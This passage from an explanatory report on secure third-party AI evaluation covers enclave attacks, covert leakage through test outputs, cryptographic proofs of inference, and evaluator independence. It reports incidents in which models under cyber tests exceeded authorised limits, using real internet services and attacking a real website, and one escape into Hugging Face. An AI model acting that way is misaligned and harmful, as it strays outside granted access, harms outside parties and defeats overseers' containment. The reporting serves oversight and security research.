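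AMD's chips have had similar trouble. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from Milan, the first generation of AMD servers with the current type of enclave. With that secret, they could forge an attestation report for any version of the firmware. AMD replied that it didn't need to act, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. An evaluator can protect itself by refusing reports from Milan chips. Another attack, Fabricked, let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge reports, according to Tom's Hardware. Shen and Qin say AMD has issued updates against attacks of this kind.

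### When the machine's owner has a stake

A stranger would struggle to carry out a physical attack on a large cloud provider. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. Once inside, an attacker could carry out TEE.fail in about 15 minutes by the engineer's estimate, or three by Schneier's. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

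The guards work for the machine's owner, so they offer little protection against an owner who might want the secrets. The evaluator's questions are at risk if the developer owns the machine, and the developer's weights are at risk if the evaluator owns it. KU Leuven also mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes of attack, and says an attacker could leave no trace.

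An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out. Sakurai proposes that whoever runs the machines issue a certificate for each chip's unique identifier. The evaluator then checks that its report came from a certified chip, which took about five milliseconds in tests. Intel has a similar scheme, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Both schemes would stop someone from passing off a server in a basement as one in Google's data centre, but they wouldn't help an evaluator who is worried about Google itself. Sakurai's proposal explicitly doesn't cover attackers who can access the organisation's own machines.

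One remedy is to rent the machine from a cloud provider with no stake in the test, but Google would then have to put Gemini's weights in a competitor's data centre and rely on the same imperfect hardware to protect them.

### The operator and the chip maker do not collude

An enclave's protection can fail if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the service that verified the attestation report. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, so in principle Google would have needed a chip maker's help to read AVERI's prompts. But Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps that made the protection depend more on trusting Google alone.

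One thing enclaves still leave to trust is the proprietary part of Gemini's inference code, which AVERI could not fully inspect and syft-restrict could not check. Inference code has to handle the prompts in readable form, so hidden code could in principle have copied them.

Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact operating system that ran in the enclave. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and someone outside Google has validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. The Ritual engineer describes another problem with the firmware that starts Google's confidential machines. Google publishes the compiled firmware but not its source code, so a customer can confirm that it is what Google meant to run but can't easily tell what it does.

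The last gap is that Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator that relies on it must trust Google that the enclave is genuine.

Companies may be forced to collude. The Ritual engineer suggests that a government could secretly order a cloud provider to give it access and a chip maker to hand over keys. This assumes that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' root keys, which the engineer concedes is speculation. The engineer's example is the national security letter, of which the US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. But those letters cover limited customer records, not encryption keys, so such an order would need some other legal power. Still, an evaluator such as Singapore's AI Safety Institute might reasonably care that Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies under the authority of one government.

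Trask and colleagues argue that the set-up is still better than a promise to keep no logs, mainly because it guards against accidents. Under such a promise, a faulty setting could still put the questions into a training set. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

With an enclave, the questions don't pass through the developer's ordinary systems in readable form, so Google would probably have had to do something deliberate to get them, such as planting code to copy them or signing a false report. Suppose a no-logging promise leaves a 2% chance of an accidental leak and a 0.5% chance of a deliberate one, or about 2.5% in total. If the enclave prevents nine in ten accidents and no deliberate leaks, the total falls to 0.7%. A deliberate leak also requires people to stay quiet. The Ritual engineer quotes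 Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that a single whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business.

OpenMined said in its announcement of the pilot that Google DeepMind "was unable to see" the prompts and responses. The technical report supports only the weaker claim that Google was unlikely to see them without tampering.

### The output reveals nothing

Private material can also leave an enclave in the results. The size of the output limits how much can get out this way. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits (two bytes) each fills

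$$70\times 10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bytes} = 140\ \text{GB}.$$

A thousand pass-or-fail results carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. At that rate, an evaluator would have to run the test about 1.1 billion times to extract as much data as the weights contain. If the enclave releases only the number of passes, the result has 1,001 possible values and carries at most $\log_2 1001$ bits, or about 10. The audit code in the design by Schnabl and colleagues likewise releases a single combined result.

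Activations take up far more space. One vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers is about 16 KB, so the number of vectors that equals the weights in volume is

$$\frac{140\times 10^{9}}{8{,}192\times 2}\approx 8.5\ \text{million}.$$

A model produces one such vector for each token at each layer. An evaluator who copies the vectors from a single layer reaches that volume after 8.5 million tokens. Copying them from every layer of an 80-layer model takes only about 107,000 tokens, roughly one long agent transcript.

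These figures put an upper bound on the size of a leak, but they don't measure its harm. Much of the information in 8.5 million vectors may be repetitive, and someone who has them can't necessarily rebuild the model. But even a very small leak can be disastrous. The key to an encrypted copy of the weights may be only 256 bits long. If the evaluator's program could read that key inside the enclave, it could encode the key in 256 of its 1,000 pass-or-fail results, and anyone with those results and the encrypted file could then decrypt the weights. A paragraph explaining a secret step in building a weapon would also be a small leak, at about a kilobyte.

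The two sides can make such leaks harder by agreeing on a fixed format for the results, limiting the output of each test and of all tests combined, and having someone read any free text before it leaves. Schnabl and colleagues run the test code in a sandbox within the enclave, which should keep it away from the keys. They also start each user's session in a fresh enclave with cleared memory. They acknowledge that someone could still extract information about the model by sending it prompts. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit that would apply similar limits to data from a model's internals.

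Tight limits on what leaves the enclave make the results less useful. An evaluator who sees only a single score can't tell which questions the model got wrong or whether a failure was serious. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI took full answers out of the enclave, which revealed little about the model because Google already sold access to it. But a large enough set of answers from an unreleased model could help someone distil it before launch.

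Results can also expose the evaluator's secrets. A developer that learns its score after every attempt can keep adjusting its model until the score rises, without seeing the test questions.

### The tested model is the one customers use

To help show that it hasn't switched models, a developer can commit to one by publishing a hash of its weights,

$$h = H(W),$$

before the test begins. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, and the enclave can compute it again from the file it loads. If the two hashes match, the enclave has tested the file the developer committed to. Someone then has to show that the public service runs weights with the same hash, either by running the service in an enclave or with a zero-knowledge proof. Trask and colleagues report no such check for the Gemini pilot.

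Schnabl and colleagues point out that this link would also catch honest mistakes, such as a developer mixing up audit results or releasing the wrong version. After an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use the link to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

But a hash of the weights covers only part of what a customer uses. The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt (instructions a developer or deployer places before a conversation), or when someone switches a filter off. Fine-tuning after the test normally changes the hash, so customers can tell that the model is different but not whether the difference matters. A developer can also store the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, which modifies the model as it runs but leaves the hash of the original weights file unchanged.

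The developer could instead commit to the whole system:

$$h_{\text{system}} = H\big(H(W)\,\|\,H(A)\,\|\,H(S)\,\|\,H(F)\big),$$

where $A$ is any adapter, $S$ the system prompt and $F$ the filters with their settings. Changing any part changes $h_{\text{system}}$. In practice it would change constantly. A business such as the pharmacy writes its own system prompt, and a developer that discovers a new jailbreak wants to update its filters the same day. If every change required a new test, developers would have a reason to put off urgent repairs. Publishing the four hashes separately would at least let customers see which part had changed.

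A matching hash also doesn't show how many other models the developer tried. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading developer had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the best result. Suppose 27 equally good models each take a 500-question test and get about half the questions right, with independent random variation. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. On average, the best of the 27 will score about two standard errors, or roughly 4.5 points, above its true ability through luck.

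An enclave would correctly certify this score as genuine. The public log that Schnabl and colleagues propose would help if the enclave had to record every test in it, because readers could then see the other 26 results.

### Who is left to trust

Users of AMD's enclaves have to trust the company not to have built a backdoor into the chip, to keep its root keys safe, to write sound firmware and to issue authentic certificates, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). In a double-blind evaluation, they have to trust several other parties as well.

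| Trusted party | What the others rely on it to do | What could expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Make sound chips and protect its keys | Security researchers; a leak of the keys |
| Owner of the machine | Keep interposers and spying software away from it | A whistleblower; for some software attacks, unusual memory activity that a monitor in the enclave can detect |
| Verifier of the attestation report | Give an honest verdict | A second check against the chip maker's own certificates |
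| Authors and reviewers of the enclave's software | Leave no flaw or hidden way out | An independent rebuild or review; an attack that uses the flaw |
| Developer | Submit the model it sells and report later changes | A hash that doesn't match; a repeat of the test after release |
| Evaluator | Run the agreed test, mark it fairly and not try to extract the model | The developer's review of the code and output; a second evaluator |

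Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers, so that a reader can choose which maker to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, since a forger would have to defeat every enclave to make the results agree. But each enclave holds a copy of the secrets. If each of three enclaves has an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 5.9%.

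Theft of questions is particularly hard to detect because the evaluator still has its own copy. The evaluator can mix in a few made-up facts that appear nowhere else, and later test the developer's new models on them. If a model can reproduce the facts, the questions have leaked. The test would miss a developer that read the questions but kept them out of its training data.

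## Proofs and encrypted computation without trusted hardware

Running the same audit on enclaves from several chip makers reduces reliance on any one maker, but each enclave is still secure only if its chip's secrets don't leak. Some cryptographic methods don't depend on secure chips. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that the weights it committed to produced a given score, without revealing the weights. Secure multi-party computation lets a developer and an evaluator run a test together on secrets split into pieces, so that neither can read the other's. Homomorphic encryption lets a service classify a prompt that it cannot read. These ideas are decades old, and the main obstacle to using them in safety tests has been the amount of computation needed to apply them to language models.

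### A proved score, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a secret model does on 500 multiple-choice questions.

1. The developer publishes a commitment $C$ to its weights $W$, such as a hash.
2. The auditor sends the questions $Q$ and the marking rule. It waits for the commitment first, so that the developer can't choose a model to suit the questions.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the score $s$ with a proof of the statement

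$$\text{there is a } W \text{ such that } \mathrm{Commit}(W)=C \text{ and } \mathrm{Score}(W,Q)=s.$$

4. The auditor runs a checking program on $C$, $Q$, $s$ and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects.

The proof guards against cheating through a property called knowledge soundness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines this to mean that a developer whose proof passes must hold weights that fit the statement. Goyal and colleagues simulated a cheating developer that returned the model's response to a different input. Such a developer could not produce a valid proof, because the statement ties the answers to the questions.

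The auditor learns the score and usually the model's architecture. The developer learns every question, because it has to run the model on them. In the notation of the mutual privacy problem, the basic version protects $P_M$ but not $P_E$. This is acceptable for an auditor that writes new questions for each test, but not for a weapons laboratory, which can't show its questions to the developer.

Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If a developer claims that $XY = Z$, the auditor can pick a random list of numbers $r$ and check whether

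$$X(Yr) = Zr.$$

If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime $p$ and $Z$ contains any error, the check passes with probability at most $1/p$. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 550 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 200 million. The auditor has to see the matrices in this simple version, but modern proof systems use related random checks on committed numbers that the auditor never sees.

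The developer has to do a lot of work, because it must commit to many of the model's intermediate values. For one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, that is about 600 billion values.

### From small models to 400 billion parameters

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) packages such proofs into certificates of a model's accuracy or fairness. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without talking to the prover. The weights are private but the test inputs are public, so a developer could train its model on the test and then produce a valid proof of a high score.

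*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extended the idea to training. Its system, ZkAudit, first proves that the developer trained the hidden weights on a hidden dataset it had committed to. It then proves that the answer to an auditor's question about the data or the model is correct. ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, still describes proofs of training as at the prototype stage.

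Even in late 2025, proving a language model's computation looked too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) gives a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B with the *ZKTorch* (2025) system. For the 2024 system zkLLM, it gives 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token, but a developer that waits until the reply is finished can put the whole text through the model in one pass. zkLLM's 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token.

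*Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) proved complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so the system is unsuitable for models whose weights are secret.

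Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that does hide the weights. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving took about 72 times as much processor time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

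| System | Model | Proving time | Seconds per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch (2025) | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 s per token | 2,646 | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | About 110 tokens a second | 0.009 | Yes |

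The systems ran on different hardware, so the figures are only roughly comparable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that zkLLM's public code, run on a different card, took about 1.9 times as long as its developers had reported.

According to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default covers a single token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, and the auditor can mark the answers itself. If each of the 500 questions takes up a window of 1,024 tokens, one H100 would finish the proofs in about 78 minutes, for less than \$3 at \$2 an hour. The auditor would download 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and check them in under two and a half hours. A test marked on long answers is harder. FlashProve can check every token of a reply, but Solberg says that it then applies a looser criterion and accepts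 a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter one.

The proofs from both systems also cover a slightly different model from the one a developer would normally run. Computers usually round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds them, so Sable and FlashProve use whole-number arithmetic instead. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, and scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on a general knowledge test. FlashProve's choices differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Unless the developer serves the whole-number version to its customers, the proved score is for a slightly different model from the one they use.

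### The distance to a frontier model

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their sizes, so outsiders cannot measure the gap exactly, but the difference in parameter count may not be large. An open model with a trillion parameters is only 2.5 times the size of Maverick, and proving time depends more on how many parameters a model uses for each token than on its total size.

Length is a bigger problem, because FlashProve's published timings are for 1,024 tokens, while an agent's transcript can run to more than 100,000. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to all the earlier ones, takes work that grows with the square of the length. Sable took 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and attention was about half of the work. A text eight times as long would need 64 times as much work for attention and eight times as much for everything else, so the total time would grow about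 36-fold, to four hours, if the proof still fitted in memory. The 16,384-token proof already used 72 of the processor's 96 gigabytes.

All four systems in the table ran on models with public weights. Anthropic has not published a proof for any Claude model, although FlashProve could hide the weights.

### Proving only a sample

A developer can save work by proving only part of the calculation, provided it doesn't know in advance which part. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the developer commits to its results before a random choice determines which of the model's layers it must prove. The researchers tried this on models up to Llama-2-70B, though the result for that model comes from a single run.

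Llama-2-70B has 80 layers. If a developer tampers with one layer and has to prove eight chosen at random, the chance of catching the tampering is 10%. Over 20 answers, each with a fresh sample, the chance rises to 88%. A developer that swapped in a different model would have changed every layer, so even one proved layer would expose the swap.

The random choice of layers has to come from a source the developer can't control, such as public random numbers drawn after the commitment. If software instead derives the choice from the developer's own commitment, the developer can change some irrelevant detail and commit again until the tampered layer isn't chosen. If eight of 80 layers are checked, that would take about 1.1 attempts on average.

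*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, in which the developer commits to everything the model computed and then reveals a few paths through it. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But each check shows the auditor some of the model's weights, so repeated checks reveal more and more of the model.

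A similar approach could help tie a test to the public service. If FlashProve's overhead is 72 times, proving every answer would take far too much computing, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7%. If a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, proofs of 44 randomly chosen answers would have a 99% chance of exposing it. The customer or auditor would have to choose which answers to have proved after receiving them. Like a matching hash, a proof about the weights would not show whether the system prompt or filter had changed.

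### Computing on split secrets

Secure multi-party computation can hide the questions as well as the weights. To split a secret number $x$, its owner picks a random number $r$, keeps $x-r$ and gives $r$ to the other side, with all arithmetic modulo some large number. Each piece looks random without the other. To add two secrets, each side adds the pieces it holds.

Multiplication is harder. The two sides need pieces of three numbers prepared in advance: random $a$ and $b$, and their product $c=ab$. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal $d=x-a$ and $e=y-b$, which give nothing away because $a$ and $b$ are random. They can then each work out a piece of the product from

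$$xy = c + db + ea + de.$$

A developer could split its weights this way, and an evaluator could split its questions. They would combine pieces only at the end, to recover the score from its two halves.

According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), a language model needs billions of multiplications, and messages between the parties account for much of the overhead. PUMA, an earlier system cited in *FESC* (2026), took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. At that rate, 500 one-token answers would take about 42 hours, and long questions would take longer. An evaluator might accept that delay for a test before release, but LLaMA-7B is tiny by current standards.

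Many of the faster systems also assume that everyone follows the procedure. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduced the delay of an earlier two-party system by about a quarter on BERT-large, a small language model. However, its security guarantee holds only if participants run the agreed program, though they may try to learn what they can from it. A developer could cheat by submitting the pieces of a better-behaved model. Detecting this would require an additional proof, which would take more computation.

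### Screening a prompt the service cannot read

Homomorphic encryption needs only one computer to do the work. The pharmacy from earlier would encrypt a customer's message and send it to the classifier vendor. The vendor would run its classifier on the encrypted message and return an encrypted verdict that only the pharmacy could decrypt. This works because operations on encrypted numbers carry over to the numbers inside, so adding the encryptions of 2 and 3 gives an encryption of 5. But each encrypted number contains random noise, which grows with every multiplication. The software has to refresh the number before the noise makes the result unreadable, in a slow step called bootstrapping.

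Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small this way on an H100. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each token of the reply took another 544 seconds. A 100-token reply from this 2019 model would take more than 16 hours.

A classifier has less to do, since it returns only a verdict. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tested a 12-layer model on a 103-token input, and one classification still took 1.86 hours on one graphics processor. The client also had to re-encrypt intermediate results. At that speed, the pharmacy's million messages a month would occupy about 2,500 processors and cost \$3.7 million at \$2 an hour, compared with \$20 for ordinary hosted screening in the earlier example.

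Because the vendor can't read the verdict, it also can't act on it. That is fine for the pharmacy, which wants to block harmful messages itself. But the arrangement would be useless to a developer trying to catch someone who misuses its model, because the user would hold the key and could ignore the verdict.

### Waiting for cryptography

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters and proposed enclaves instead. FlashProve and Sable disproved this within seven months. Their speed is the best argument for waiting, because Intel can't fix its current chips against TEE.fail, whereas a proof doesn't depend on any secret in a chip.

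Zero-knowledge proofs replace only part of what an enclave does. They make a score hard to falsify, and they can keep the weights secret while the developer runs the model. To keep the questions secret too, the developer and evaluator would need multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption, which are much further from being practical for a frontier model. An evaluator could reasonably ask for proofs now if it has multiple-choice questions it can discard after use, but one with classified questions might have to wait years for these other methods.

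Waiting for better cryptography also leaves models untested in the meantime. In the earlier illustrative figures, a check was worth $0.015H$, where $H$ is the harm averted, and an enclave left a 0.7% chance of a leak, for an expected loss of $0.007L$. Before counting the cost of safeguards, waiting makes sense only if $H$ is less than about $0.47L$. The two sides could also combine the tools by producing a proof inside an enclave. Someone who broke the chip could then steal secrets but could not forge the score.

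Even when the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker, it still has to trust the people who write the proof software. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a general-purpose proof system, that let a dishonest prover pass off false equations as true. An AI tool found the flaw, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. FlashProve's team used the proof checker Lean to verify the security of its protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. A forged proof that exploited such a mismatch would pass the auditor's check, so the auditor would probably learn of it only when someone found the flaw.

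A proof also cannot make up for a bad test. If 5% of the answers in the auditor's key are wrong, a valid proof will show a score of 95% for a model that answers every question correctly. A developer that chooses its own test can prove an excellent score on questions that have little to do with the danger.

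## Whether the evaluator can be trusted, and who controls the findings

A proof can show that a score is genuine, but someone has to choose a sensible test, run it safely and tell people the results. An outside evaluator must keep the developer's secrets, contain the model it is testing and report honestly. It can do two of these well and still fail at the third. For example, an honest laboratory with well-isolated machines can lose a laptop with confidential notes on it. A firm that keeps its client's secrets may still approve false accounts. In July 2026, two evaluators failed at containment, though neither is known to have leaked a developer's secrets or hidden what happened.

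### Tests that went out of bounds

Cybersecurity evaluators often ask a model to break into simulated computers. The UK's AI Security Institute started such a test on 25 July. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the institute had found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The models had used real internet services in ways the institute had not authorised and the task did not require.

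The institute had connected the test to the internet so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't cover what they could do on the open internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause.

Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. If the first event came soon after the test began, the models were out of bounds for roughly three days before anyone noticed. In that case, halving the detection time would have saved about a day and a half, compared with about half an hour from halving the response time.

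Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, meant to run its tests without an internet connection and told the models they had none. But someone had misconfigured the test environment, and a model acted against a real website that it apparently mistook for part of the simulation. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data when OpenAI published its account, but the audit was still under way.

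Willison (2026) points out in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that Irregular also hosted the misconfigured environment behind incidents that Anthropic disclosed. One evaluator's mistake therefore affected rival developers together, which is the shared-supplier risk calculated earlier.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI says the institute told it on 3 August, six days after discovering the activity. An evaluator may need a few days to work out what happened, but until the developer is told, it can't check whether its model is doing the same thing elsewhere.

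The earlier formula for trust cost covered leaks, misuse and falsified results. A model that gets out of a test is none of these, since the weights may never leave the developer's machines. Counting it requires another term:

$$T = p_L L + p_M M + p_F F + p_C C + S,$$

where $p_C$ is the added chance that a tested model escapes its limits and $C$ is the harm if it does. Much of $C$ falls on strangers, such as the owner of the website.

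Keeping tests inside the company would not obviously have been safer, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test OpenAI ran itself and broke into Hugging Face in the same month. Because $p_C$ counts only added risk, hiring an outsider adds nothing to it if the developer would otherwise run the same test with the same chance of an escape.

### Testing without the safeguards

Evaluators often work with a more dangerous version of a model than customers get. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that evaluators of cyber and biological risks tested the company's models both with and without safeguards. The AI Security Institute also disabled the classifiers that screen for cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do without them.

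Those classifiers might also have stopped a model that strayed outside the test. Suppose a model without safeguards strays in one run in 1,000, and an evaluator runs it 1,000 times. The chance that it strays at least once is 63%. If the safeguards would have blocked nine in ten of these incidents, leaving them on would reduce the chance to 9.5%, but the test would then measure the safeguards as well as the model.

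An evaluator testing a model with its safeguards off needs tighter security than an ordinary customer, including isolation that holds even if the model misbehaves, monitoring that raises an alarm within minutes, and close control of logins. This limits what small evaluators can do, because a group with good ideas for tests may not be able to afford a security team.

Cutting off internet access would remove much of the danger, but a model that can't download tools may look weaker than it is. An evaluator could put copies of common tools inside the closed network, though it would have to guess which ones the model might need.

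The AI Security Institute stopped the related tests and isolated the machines. Irregular paused its tests, notified those affected, added safeguards to the environment and began writing a paper on containment, with OpenAI's participation. OpenAI promised to review how it identifies high-risk tests and how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also planned to set expectations for isolation, monitoring, credential handling and when to stop a test, and to clarify how quickly evaluators should report an incident. These plans were made within days of the incidents, so they don't show that later tests were safer.

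### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's staff have to decide what an evaluator may see, and sharing too much or too little can do harm. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

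The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact. He and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not describe what they had done. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

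The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
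- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

In a joint letter of 8 October, the three also denied giving *The Information* the concerns it had reported about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

An outsider can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records, and the three people who lost their jobs have reasons to give the account that favours them most. The published statements don't accuse METR of leaking anything it received. If someone broke the rules, the breach may have been in how material left OpenAI, with METR only receiving it.

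The case still affects evaluators, because their work depends on employees who will answer questions. If an engineer could be fired for sharing too much but faces no penalty for sharing too little, the safe choice is to withhold a document from an assessor, even one that would explain a gap in the logs. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors much more tightly. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the first of these fears has not come true.

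Written rules on what a contact may share could reduce the danger for both sides. OpenAI's pilot partly does this by approving certain employees in advance to speak with assessors. If anyone else approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee who wants to report a problem quietly would have to accept that the company will know about the conversation.

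### What an evaluator learns from rivals

An evaluator that works for several developers knows things that each would like to learn about the others. For its early 2026 risk report, METR received access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their work was progressing. A rival would find the information about their pace very useful when planning its own releases.

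When an evaluator has $n$ rival clients, knowledge can pass from any one of them to any of the other $n-1$, which gives $n(n-1)$ possible routes. Going from two clients to four raises the number of routes from two to 12. Knowledge can pass even if the evaluator never sends anyone a document, because an assessor who has seen one company solve a problem may ask another company a question that gives the solution away.

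The usual remedy is to give each client a separate team and forbid the teams to discuss their work. But a shared evaluator is useful partly because it can compare clients, and a team that has seen only one company's monitors doesn't know whether a gap in them is normal or alarming. METR instead wrote a private report for each participant, then a public report that included confidential information only if participants had agreed to release it.

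Evaluators should share some findings with other companies. If an evaluator finds that one company's monitors miss some of its agents, other companies should probably check their own monitors, but a strict confidentiality agreement could stop the evaluator from telling them. Irregular did inform several developers about incidents in its shared test environment. A contract could allow an evaluator to warn other companies about a type of flaw without naming the company where it was found or giving enough detail to exploit the flaw.

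### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. Let $V$ be the value to the evaluator of future access and $r$ the chance that a critical report costs it that access. Let $R$ be what the evaluator would lose if people found out that it had softened a report, and $c$ the chance that they do. An evaluator that cared only about its own interests would report candidly if

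$$cR > rV.$$

Suppose that future access is worth \$10 million to an evaluator, a critical report has a 20% chance of ending it, and being exposed for softening a report would cost the evaluator \$30 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, candour costs \$2 million on average and softening the report costs \$1.5 million, so the evaluator has a financial reason to soften it. A second evaluator who checks the same model might raise the chance of exposure to 10%, which would make candour the better choice. A contract that guarantees access for several years would also favour candour, because it lowers the chance that a critical report ends access. Real evaluators also care about safety and their own integrity, but financial pressure can lead even honest people to choose gentler words or ask less awkward questions.

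Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, shows how an evaluator can give in to a client that pays it. In 2000, it earned \$25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another \$27 million for other services. In early 2001, one of its accounting specialists, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December, after it emerged that its accounts had hidden large debts. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies.

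The \$52 million Enron paid Andersen was only about half a percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the account mattered far more to the people in Houston who ran it. An AI evaluator with many funders could also be open to influence if one team's careers depend on one developer. Andersen had a great deal to lose, but that did not protect the public, perhaps because the people involved thought they were unlikely to be caught.

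METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept access and tokens (free use of the models) from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Refusing fees removes one motive for flattery, but evaluators still need access from the company to test an unreleased model.

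AI evaluators are easier to dismiss than Andersen was, because a developer that loses patience with a voluntary evaluator can often do without one. The law required Enron to have an auditor, so if it had dismissed Andersen, it would have had to hire another. Midjourney, which makes image-generation software, banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its product reproduced scenes from films, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

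There is also evidence of independence, as evaluators sometimes criticise the companies they rely on. METR published an embarrassing flaw in Anthropic's monitoring, Transluce announced that its access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised, and Apollo's head of research complained in public while Apollo was still negotiating with OpenAI. METR has also tested two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement. However, outsiders cannot tell how many criticisms evaluators have left out.

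### Ties to companies and to a movement

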